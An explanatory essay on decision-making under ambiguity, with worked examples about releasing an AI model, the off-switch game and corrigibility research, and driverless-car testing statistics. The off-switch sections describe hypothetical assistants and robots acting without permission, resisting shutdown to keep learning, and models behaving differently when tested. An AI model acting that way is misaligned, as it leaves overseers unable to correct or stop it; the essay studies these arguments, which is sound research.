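Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

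No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers red to black must think that P(red) > P(black). If they also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", they must think that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. How much they value $100 doesn't matter, since every bet has the same prize. A minority of people choose black and then "red or yellow", which leads to the same kind of contradiction.

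Both patterns violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a result that two options share in some state should not affect the choice between them. The two pairs of bets differ only in what a yellow ball pays, which is nothing on either bet in the first pair and $100 on both in the second.

Ellsberg tried the choices on some leading theorists of the time. Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, and Savage himself broke them too. This was awkward for Savage because he had offered his axioms as rules that people would want to follow once they had thought about them. Marschak and Savage understood the conflict and kept their choices anyway, so their violations could not be dismissed as careless mistakes.

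### The worst plausible average

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the usual choices a mathematical foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. In their theory, a person has a set of probability distributions instead of one. The person works out each option's expected utility under every distribution, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

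For the urn, the set contains every distribution in which the probability of red is 1/3 and that of black is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. If utility is proportional to money, red is always worth $33.33, while black is worth nothing in the worst case. "Red or yellow" is worth $33.33 in its worst case, and "black or yellow" is always worth $66.67. The rule therefore picks red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as most people do.

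Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms, as Savage did with his. They weaken his requirements and add one they call uncertainty aversion. Under this axiom, someone who is indifferent between two options should like a random mixture of them at least as much. A bet on black might have no chance of winning, and so might a bet on yellow, but a person who tosses a fair coin to choose between them has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The axiom allows people to value the coin toss for removing the ambiguity.

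Suppose the company in the release example can say only that the chance of its model being unsafe is between 5% and 25%. If the chance is p, releasing is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 10 − 60p. This is 7 if the chance is 5% and −5 if it is 25%, so a company that follows the worst-case rule withholds the model. A company that averages the possible chances and arrives at 10% releases the model, because releasing is then worth 4. It would also release at 15%, the middle of the range, because releasing would still be worth 1.

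Under this rule, the decision depends on the worst average, −5, not the worst outcome, −50. The rule would permit the release if the company could show that the chance of danger was below 1/6. It is therefore milder than withholding any model that might be unsafe, though it has something in common with the "cannot rule out" standard that some developers apply to dangerous capabilities.

The rule also doesn't always favour withholding, because it applies the worst case to both options, not only to release. Suppose the model could find security flaws in other companies' software, and withholding it would leave a chance of between 5% and 40% that criminals exploit those flaws, at a loss of 20. In the worst case, withholding is then worth −8 and release −5, so the rule favours release.

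Ellsberg proposed a compromise. The person makes a best estimate of the probabilities and decides how confident they are in it on a scale from 0 to 1. They give the estimate that much weight and the worst case the rest. If the company's best estimate of the danger is 10%, it scores releasing at 4 × c − 5 × (1 − c), where c is its confidence, and releases if c is above 5/9. This allows for degrees of doubt, but the company now has to defend a figure for its confidence as well as one for the danger.

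### The case for averaging anyway

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg with an argument that uses a coin toss. Suppose you make the usual choices, and someone offers you two packages. In package A, you bet on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. In package B, you bet on black if it lands heads and on "red or yellow" if it lands tails. However the coin lands, you prefer the bet in package A. But whatever the colour of the ball, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give you a 50% chance of $100. Ellsberg answered that the coin had changed the problem, and that he did not find the preferences Raiffa wanted people to have compelling.

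A second argument shows how the worst-case rule can turn down a certain gain. Keep the range of 5% to 25%, and consider two bets in units of utility:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Worst average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on danger | −10 | +70 | −6 (at 5%) |
| Bet on safety | +15 | −65 | −5 (at 25%) |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 | 5 |

A company that judges each bet separately refuses both and gives up a sure gain of 5. A company with a single probability never refuses both. The expected values of the two bets add up to 5 whatever that probability is, so at least one bet must be worth 2.5 or more.

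This is less damaging if the company knows both offers are coming. It can then see that after taking one bet it would want the other, so it takes both. The company loses when the second offer is a surprise or when different people handle the two. If one department of a large company decides whether to insure against an accident and another decides whether to sell a product that depends on no accident happening, each could refuse its half of a safe combination.

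Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, suggest that people who avoid the ambiguous bets are using a habit that works well elsewhere. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet often knows the odds or can change them, so it makes sense to be wary when the odds are unknown to you. Nobody is manipulating Ellsberg's urn, so the same wariness is a mistake there. If this is right, averaging already leads to caution where caution is useful. For example, a regulator who sees only the test results that a developer chose to publish should raise its probability of danger to account for that selection.

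### The case for caution

Defenders of the worst-case rule can reply that consistency is a poor reason to invent a number. Suppose one expert says 5%, another says 25%, and the evidence favours neither. A company that acts on 10% is assuming something it doesn't know. It could average the two figures, but the evidence doesn't tell it how to weight them. With equal weights, the average is 15% and a release is worth 1, but with a weight of 60% on the second expert, the average is 17% and the company should withhold. A decision that might affect millions of people would then depend on a choice of weights that nobody can justify.

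However, the worst-case rule also needs invented numbers. The company releases if the top of its range is 16% and withholds if it is 17%, but thin evidence can't determine the top of a range any better than it can determine an average. The rule also ignores everything below the top, so it treats a range of 5% to 25% like a range of 24% to 25%, although the first gives much more reason to think the model is safe. If the only choice is between releasing and withholding, and withholding is worth 0, the company acts in both cases as if it had settled on 25%.

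A different reason for caution is that the company's list of states may be incomplete. The release table has one column for a safe model and one for an unsafe one, and the −50 covers only harms somebody has thought of. Suppose the company adds a third state, with a probability of 2%, for consequences nobody has imagined. The other two states then contribute 0.98 × 4 = 3.92 to the value of releasing. If the unimagined consequences are worth −500, releasing is worth −6.08, and if they are worth +500, it is worth 13.92. There is little evidence about which value is closer to the truth.

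Unknown benefits and harms may not cancel out, because people don't discover possibilities at random. Researchers look for the effects that interest them, and a company's staff may find it easier to imagine how their product will help than how it will cause trouble. The known possibilities may therefore be a biased sample, and it is hard to tell in which direction.

This is a serious problem for precise averages, but the worst-case rule doesn't solve it. Withholding a model can also have consequences that nobody has imagined, and if the company assigns −500 to those too, the worst cases mostly reflect its guesses about the unknown. Under another rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every plausible distribution. For the range of 5% to 25%, neither releasing nor withholding is better by this rule, but the company still has to do one of them.

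The range is more useful for deciding what to investigate. The decision changes at 1/6, so the company should look for evidence that would show whether the probability is above or below 1/6.

### Refusing free information

Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers expected value, applies to people who maximise expected utility. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use Ellsberg's urn to show how it fails for someone who follows the worst-case rule. (They label the colours differently.) The person must choose between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". Before they choose, someone offers to tell them for free whether the ball is yellow.

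Without the report, they take "black or yellow", which is worth $66.67. If they accept the report and the ball is yellow, they win either way. If it isn't yellow, they have to choose between red and black. The urn has 30 red balls and between 0 and 60 black ones, so the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. They choose red under the worst-case rule.

Judged from the start, accepting the report therefore means ending up with "red or yellow", which has a worst-case value of $33.33. The person would pay up to $33.33 not to hear the report. Someone who gave each colour a probability of 1/3 would value the bets at $66.67 with or without the report, so they would have no reason to avoid it.

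Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person should be embarrassed to refuse the report, as a statistician would be to ignore some of the data. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the person refuses the report because they expect it to lead them to a choice they now consider a mistake, not because they object to information. If they could commit in advance to betting on black whenever the ball wasn't yellow, the report would do them no harm.

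Siniscalchi also changes the bets so that the report can be useful. Without the report, the person can bet on "red or yellow" or on black alone, and the better of these is worth $33.33. With it, they could plan to bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on black if it isn't, which is worth $66.67. But they know that they would switch to red on hearing that the ball wasn't yellow, which lowers the value to $33.33. The report is therefore worth $33.33 if they can commit to the plan and nothing otherwise.

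Another solution is to keep to the original plan by force of will, but then past costs affect later choices. In an example from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, with the prize scaled up to $100, a person can first pay a fee to win $100 if the ball is yellow. They then hear that it isn't yellow and bet on red or black. If the fee is $30, they pay it and plan to bet on black, but if it is $40, they don't pay and plan to bet on red. Someone who keeps to the plan therefore bets on black only if they paid the fee, even though the fee doesn't affect which colour is likelier.

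In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele confirm that Good's theorem doesn't hold under the plausible existing decision rules for people with imprecise probabilities. They prefer rules that merely permit such people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it. That softens the conflict with Good's theorem, but a permissive rule would still allow a company to decline a free safety test.

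### Known odds and a fear of the worst

Some people are cautious even when they know the odds. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility theory for them. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains the theory by first rewriting ordinary expected utility as the value of the worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. For the release decision, this gives −50 + 0.9 × 60 = 4, as before.

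Buchak's theory applies a function r, which describes the person's attitude to risk, to each of these probabilities. If r(x) = x², improvements count for less and the worst outcome counts for more. Releasing the model is then worth −50 + 0.81 × 60 = −1.4, so the company withholds it, although it is sure that the chance of danger is exactly 10%. To release the model, it would have to be more than 91.3% confident of safety, compared with 83.3% under ordinary averaging.

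Buchak denies that this counts the same concern twice, even though the −50 was supposed to include all the weight the company gives to a disaster. She distinguishes how much a person values each outcome from how much they care about the worse possibilities when they can't be sure of a good one. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have both argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Pettigrew adds that expected utility theory can capture the preferences Buchak describes. Buchak holds in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that their arguments fail.

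People who follow her theory can also refuse free information. In an example that Campbell-Moore and Salow adapt from the economist Maurice Allais, a person holds one of 100 lottery tickets. They can take $1,000 for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing if they hold ticket 1, $2,000 if they hold one of tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 otherwise. With r(x) = x² and utility equal to money, the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = $990.10, so they take the certain $1,000.

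Suppose they could first learn whether their ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, and they would take it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Learning this therefore amounts to choosing the gamble, which they now consider worse, so they would pay up to $9.90 to avoid it. Campbell-Moore and Salow report Buchak's diagnosis that relevant evidence almost always carries some risk of leading a person to a worse choice. The likely benefit outweighs this risk for someone who maximises expected utility, but it may not for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

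Safety tests can be at least as useful to cautious companies as to others. The earlier test, for example, has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Under all three rules, the company releases the model after a clear result and withholds it after a flag.

| Rule | Release without test | Follow the test | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, 10% danger | 4 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
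| Worst case, 5% to 25% danger | −5 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Risk-weighted, 10% danger | −1.4 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

The two cautious companies would pay more for this test than the company that averages would. Without the test they would withhold the model and get 0, but a clear result would let them release it. Neither expects to depart from its plan after seeing the result, so neither has a reason to refuse the test.

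### Karnofsky's discount for rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, would keep the rule for choosing but change the estimates people put into it. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, he argues that people should not act directly on a rough estimate of an option's value, even if the method behind it does not tend to overestimate or underestimate. They should first combine the estimate with what they already believed about options of that kind, giving it less weight the rougher it is.

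A method is unbiased if its errors average zero for options of any given true value. Even with an unbiased method, options with very high estimates can be worth less, on average, than estimated. A high estimate can come from a very good option or from an ordinary option with a large error, and if very good options are rare, the error is often the more likely explanation.

Suppose the true values of a company's possible releases follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and the errors in its estimates also follow a bell curve. The company can then apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each estimate by v / (v + e), where v is the variance of the true values and e is the variance of the errors. One release has an estimated value of 40, from a quick analysis whose errors have a standard deviation of 15. Another has an estimated value of 12, from a careful analysis whose errors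 have a standard deviation of 5. The corrected values are 40 × 25/250 = 4 and 12 × 25/50 = 6, so the company should prefer the release with the lower estimate.

Karnofsky is right that acting on the 40 would be a mistake, but this is no objection to maximising expected value. The 40 is evidence about the release's value, and the expected value given that evidence is 4. A correctly calculated expected value already includes the discount he wants, so a company that reduced the 4 further because its analysis was rough would be discounting twice.

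The correction shrinks a rough forecast of disaster as much as a rough forecast of success, so it isn't a general argument for caution either. If the quick analysis had put the release at −40, the corrected value would be −4. The amount of shrinkage depends on what the company believed beforehand. If the true values of releases had a standard deviation of 15 instead of 5, the corrected values would be 20 for the quick analysis and 10.8 for the careful one, and the company should choose the release it had analysed quickly. A developer with only a few past releases, none of them much like the new model, has little evidence about which standard deviation is right.

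## The off-switch game: a machine unsure of what people want

In the examples so far, people were unsure about a machine or a treatment. A machine can also be unsure what people want, if its designers want it to serve people's preferences but can't specify them exactly. Some researchers hope that this uncertainty would lead a machine to accept correction. That depends on whether the machine can still learn something before it acts.

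Suppose a robot that cooks dinner is told to maximise 0.5 × R1 + 0.5 × R2, where R1 and R2 are reward functions (rules that give each outcome a score).

| Dinner | R1 (favours curry) | R2 (favours pasta) | Half-and-half sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pasta | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Omelette | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The halves could be probabilities, meaning that only one reward function describes the owner's taste and the robot gives each an even chance of being the right one. They could also be weights, for example, if the owner is eating with a friend who has the opposite taste and both matter equally. By Armstrong's equivalence, a robot that expects to learn nothing more acts the same way in both cases. The last column gives each dinner's expected reward if the halves are probabilities and its certain reward if they are weights, so the robot cooks the omelette either way. It would also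 cook the omelette if it gave even chances to the rewards 1.5 × R1 − 0.5 × R2 and 1.5 × R2 − 0.5 × R1, because their average is the same as that of R1 and R2.

The two cases differ once the robot can ask a question. If the halves are weights, the robot has nothing to learn by asking, and the best dinner is still worth 6. If they are probabilities, the robot can find out which dish the owner likes and cook it for a reward of 10 instead of 6, so the answer is worth 4.

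### Asking before booking a hotel

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the value of such answers to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

In the game, a machine is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine tries to maximise the human's utility and has three options. It can act without permission, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

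In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example from Russell's 2019 book in which an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, she gets 0. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

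The 8 is the value of perfect information from the release decision, with Alice as the test. Her answer reveals only whether U is positive, which is all the assistant needs to choose correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who never errs is never worse than choosing without her, and is better whenever U could be either positive or negative. They call the reasoning exactly analogous to the theorem about free evidence.

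The result depends on the human's choice being related to U. Suppose lightning, rather than Alice, switched the assistant off 40% of the time. Waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the assistant would do better to protect itself and book at once. The result also depends on the machine being uncertain. If the assistant were sure that the hotel was worth 10, Alice's approval could not add any value, and any chance that she would refuse by mistake would be a reason to bypass her.

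### When asking has a price

Alice may have to stop work to answer, or the hotel may fill up while the assistant waits. If asking costs c, deferring is worth 18 − c, so the assistant should ask when c is below 8 and book without asking when it is above 8. The limit falls quickly as the assistant becomes more confident:

| What the hotel could be worth | Book at once | Ask first, at no cost | Most that asking is worth |
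|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 110 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The second row is also Neth's example. The assistant is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, and it still defers to her if asking is free. But asking isn't worthwhile if it costs her more than 0.5.

For a range from −L to G, where G is at least as large as L, asking is worth L²/(2(L + G)). This is the chance that the booking would be bad, L/(L + G), times the average loss if it is, L/2. Suppose the range stays 100 wide and a question costs 2. The assistant then asks only if the booking's average worth is between −30 and 30. Above 30 it books without asking, and below −30 it drops the idea. The decision about buying a test has the same kind of middle band.

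*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* studies the game with costs and repeated rounds. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine learns someone's preferences by interacting with them. A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off. The paper gives the example of a household robot that asks whether to switch off before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. Nobody would want such a robot, but one that asks less often will sometimes do something its owner would have stopped.

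Competition can give machines another reason not to wait for approval. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether machines still defer to people when several machines interact. Two rival nations might each have a system that waits for human approval. If each system expects that the other may act first, both may act without approval because waiting could give the rival an advantage, although either would have waited alone.

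Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that more uncertainty strengthens the machine's incentive to defer, but that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An assistant that ignored what Alice had already told it would ask her about every hotel and rarely make a good guess of its own.

### Fully updated deference

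Suppose the assistant has worked for Alice for years and has learned all it can about her taste. It gives a certain hotel a 0.7 chance of being worth 30 to her and a 0.3 chance of being worth −20, which averages 15. It expects her to refuse a third of such hotels regardless of what they are worth to her, so her answer would tell it nothing useful. Deferring to her is worth 2/3 × 15 = 10, which is less than 15, so the assistant books the hotel even if she objects. It is still uncertain what the hotel is worth to her, but because it can learn nothing more from her, the uncertainty reduces to expected value. The assistant treats the booking as if it were worth 15 for certain and no longer has a reason to accept correction.

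Eliezer Yudkowsky and his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call this the problem of fully updated deference. It can affect what a machine does long before it has learned everything. Suppose the owner of the cooking robot wants to switch it off and cook for herself. She knows which dish she likes but cooks it less well than the robot would, so her dinner would be worth 7, compared with 6 for the robot's omelette. But if the robot can stay on, find out what she likes and then cook it, dinner is worth 10. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist the switch now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the human's use of the switch is the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

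Repeating the game creates a similar incentive. In an example from *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a machine has 100 rounds and two possible actions. If the human rejects the first proposal by ordering the machine to shut down, it does better to stay on and propose the second action. The machine defers again if the human also has a separate "wait" command, because an order to shut down then implies that no other action is worth proposing.

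Russell and Yudkowsky debated the problem in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that staying on to observe is itself an action, so a machine unsure of human preferences should ask permission to do so if it could cause any harm. Yudkowsky replied that the machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain, and that it will protect itself in advance if it can foresee this point.

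They also disagreed about how far the machine's final estimate would be from what people want. MIRI's example was a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It would ask for their favourite colour and then carry on. Russell objected that this requires a prior that gives no probability to anything else people might want. He added that people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts if the machine's final goal differed from theirs by only 0.1%. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up with an average far from human values.

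Russell's reply works if the prior is nearly right, but people need the switch most when the designers have made a mistake. Ryan Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that a machine should accept redirection even if its code contains errors. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Carey's work, suggests looking for machines that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified part works correctly. By contrast, the off-switch result holds only if the whole prior is sound.

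### Uncertainty or expected learning

Michael Cohen, in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, argues that we shouldn't rely on uncertainty about a utility function to make a machine cautious, because the machine acts cautiously only if it expects to learn more about the function. Suppose two assistants both think that a hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, but only one of them can reach her. That assistant asks her before booking, while the other, though equally uncertain, books the hotel without asking.

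Cohen measures expected learning by how far the machine's beliefs are likely to move over some future period (formally, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later distribution from the present one). This is closer to the value of information, but not quite the same. If the hotel is worth between 10 and 110 to Alice, a conversation with her could teach the assistant a lot about how much she would enjoy it, but no answer would stop the assistant from booking, so the conversation is worth nothing to its decision.

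Cohen adds that expected learning shrinks towards zero as the machine gains experience. Caution that comes from expected learning is therefore temporary. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether the shrinking happens quickly, since the theorem Cohen cited covers only the limit. Cohen answered that he believed the total expected gain over all time was finite.

Shah doesn't find fully updated deference a compelling objection in itself. He worries instead that, for very capable machines, it seems hard to write a prior guaranteed to include people's true utility function, and hard to specify how a machine should interpret people's behaviour as evidence about that function. If designers somehow solved both problems, he thinks it would be fine for the machine to be "aligned but not corrigible", maximising expected utility even though it would stop people from switching it off.

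Cohen was less sure that the problem of interpretation is prohibitively hard, but he thought the machine would need a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stopped learning much. Shah broadly agreed but noted that a household robot doesn't need the perfect cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly. So the safety of a machine that no longer defers depends on how good its beliefs were when it stopped deferring, and people have to judge those beliefs while they can still correct the machine.

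### A human who may give the wrong answer

Neth gives two reasons why a machine might not defer, even in a single round with free questions. One is that it might not value learning, either because it follows one of the theories on which an agent can refuse free information or because it doubts that it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation in general, so a real machine could at best approximate it. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an agent with such doubts must sometimes refuse relevant evidence even when it is free.

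The other reason is that the machine might not expect to learn the human's true preference. Alice could mislead the assistant or deceive herself, or the assistant could mishear her. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth. In the example with a range of −10 to 90, deferring is then worth

40.5 × (1 − ε) − 0.5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking at once is worth 40, so the assistant stops deferring if the error rate ε is above about 1.2%. At an error rate of 2%, the hotel is still worth about 2.8 on average after Alice says no.

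This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because an assistant that defers to Alice has to do what she says as well as learn from it. One that only listens can still choose what to do afterwards, so at an error rate of 2% it could listen to her and then book the hotel anyway.

The 1.2% limit applies to an assistant that was already 90% sure. With the original range of −40 to 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, so the assistant defers unless Alice is wrong more than about 31% of the time. It also matters which mistakes Alice makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 27% of the time about a hotel worth 3 or −3 to her, but less than 1% of the time about one worth 15. With the range of −10 to 90, she is then wrong about 4% of the time overall, but deferring is worth about 40.4, so the assistant still asks. Neth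 is still right that deference isn't guaranteed, but his low limit depends on Alice being as likely to err about an excellent hotel as about a mediocre one.

It can be right for a machine not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Neth accepts that ignoring a human can look reasonable if the machine has a reasonable prior. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right goal, and now they have to specify the right prior, which is presumably just as hard. In another case, which Neth borrows from Russell, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine were confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough about people's answers, it would go ahead without asking.

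These results are theoretical and concern machines that maximise expected utility. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current AI systems obviously corresponds to a rule of maximising expected utility. The results show what follows from an argument for deference but don't predict how often a particular model will resist shutdown.

### A machine that knows something the human doesn't

Even a human who never makes a mistake may lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has a piece of code to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

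| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, so the best policy for both includes acting without permission. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could make the whole decision herself, and the average would rise to 2.

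Full disclosure removes the conflict in this example, but partial measures can make it worse. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the machine less, sometimes makes the best policy less deferential. Allowing limited communication can have the same effect.

### Deference as a goal of its own

A designer could instead make deference a separate goal, so that the machine defers even when it expects to learn nothing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a machine with five separate utilities, including deference, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth and doing its task. These are ranked so strictly that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. But such a machine would also obey mistaken orders.

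The hotel example shows why a designer might accept this. With a range of −10 to 90 and an error rate of 2%, the assistant calculates that deferring is worth 39.68, which is 0.32 less than booking at once. Suppose the designers think there is a 1% chance that the assistant's prior is badly wrong and the hotel would really be worth −40 to Alice. In that case deferring would be better by 39.2, since she would approve the hotel by mistake only 2% of the time. Weighted by its 1% chance, this gain adds 0.39 to the expected value of deferring, while the loss in the other 99% of cases subtracts only about 0.32. The designers should therefore want the assistant to defer, even though it calculates that booking is better. If they could write their doubt into its prior, its own calculation would lead it to defer. Giving it a separate goal of deferring also covers mistakes that they can't describe in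 advance.

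## Driverless cars: what it costs to prove that failures are rare

Designers who doubt a machine's judgement can test it before they rely on it. In the earlier release decision, one test gave one result. The most direct way to test for a rare disaster is to run the system many times and count its failures, but this can take an impractical number of runs. Driverless cars illustrate how many runs are needed, because the failure rate of human drivers is a known benchmark and one company's cars have now driven hundreds of millions of miles.

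### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that still fits a clean record reasonably well, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The tester needs 300 trials without a failure to claim a rate below 1%, and 3 million to claim a rate below one in a million. If the system fails once in the n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

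Being 95% confident in this sense means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, because calculating that probability requires a prior. The bound also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use, which may not be true of an AI model that recognises a test.

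### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To be 95% confident that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

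Those 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume no deaths at all. Stronger claims take longer, as these figures for the same hundred cars show:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures in the test) | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 3.9 million miles, 2 months |
| The rate is within 20% of the estimate | 8.8 billion miles, 400 years | 125 million miles, 5.7 years |
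| The rate is lower than for human drivers (if it is really 20% lower) | 11 billion miles, 500 years | 161 million miles, 7.3 years |

The mileage in the last row would give the company an 80% chance of proving the improvement if it is real. Proving an improvement of only 5% in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. The figures for injuries are much smaller because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

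Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish that their cars are safe by test driving alone before selling them. They recommend adding simulations, focused tests and pilot studies, but expect some uncertainty to remain.

### How much depends on the prior

A regulator may not need proof at 95% confidence. Suppose a new car's design is either good, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or flawed, with 5. The regulator wants to allow the car if it is expected to cause fewer deaths than human drivers would. Expected deaths are proportional to the mean death rate, so the choice depends only on that mean. The mean is below the human rate of 1.09 if the probability of a flawed design is below about 18.5%.

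Each clean mile lowers that probability a little. Over n miles, a flawed design avoids any death with probability e^(−5n/100,000,000), and a good one with probability e^(−0.2n/100,000,000). Bayes' rule then gives the number of clean miles the regulator needs before allowing the car:

| Initial probability of a flaw | Expected deaths per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | none |
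| 30% | 1.64 | 13 million |
| 50% | 2.60 | 31 million |
| 90% | 4.52 | 77 million |

All of these are well below 275 million miles, but whether the test is short, long or unnecessary depends on how likely the regulator initially thinks a flaw is. A test the size of Google's, 1.3 million miles, would hardly change that opinion. If the test passed without a death, a 50% probability of a flaw would fall to 48.4%, and a 10% probability would fall to 9.5%. Two regulators who began with those figures would still disagree about whether to allow the car.

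The rates of 0.2 and 5 are assumptions too. If a flawed design caused 2 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 5, we would need a much longer record without deaths to tell a good design from a flawed one.

A prior that looks neutral doesn't help. The safety engineers' method from the first section treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Applied to deaths per mile after Google's test, it gives a mean of about one death per 1.3 million miles, roughly 70 times the human rate. Nearly all of that figure comes from the prior, which gives weight to rates that no one seriously thought possible, such as one death every two miles.

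### Releasing the cars early or waiting

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying their release for years of testing also leads to deaths. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compare releasing the cars sooner with waiting longer. Their model calculates road deaths each year with and without driverless cars. Users supply the inputs, such as how safe the cars are at first, how quickly they improve and how quickly people adopt them. Kalra and Groves stress in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) that the model doesn't predict any of these.

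They ran it on 500 scenarios, comparing releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the possible gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30.

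In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. By 2035 they are about 90% safer, and 40 years after their introduction they account for 80% of all miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another scenario, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, which happens in 2040. People then adopt them faster, so the cars account for 80% of miles within 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

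This argument relies especially on one condition of the reduction to expected value, that no evidence worth waiting for arrives before the choice. The company that bought a test could learn by delaying its release, but Kalra and Groves assume that driverless cars improve mainly through use. A regulator who waits therefore loses the experience that would improve the cars, as well as lives. Waiting could do about as well as early release only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

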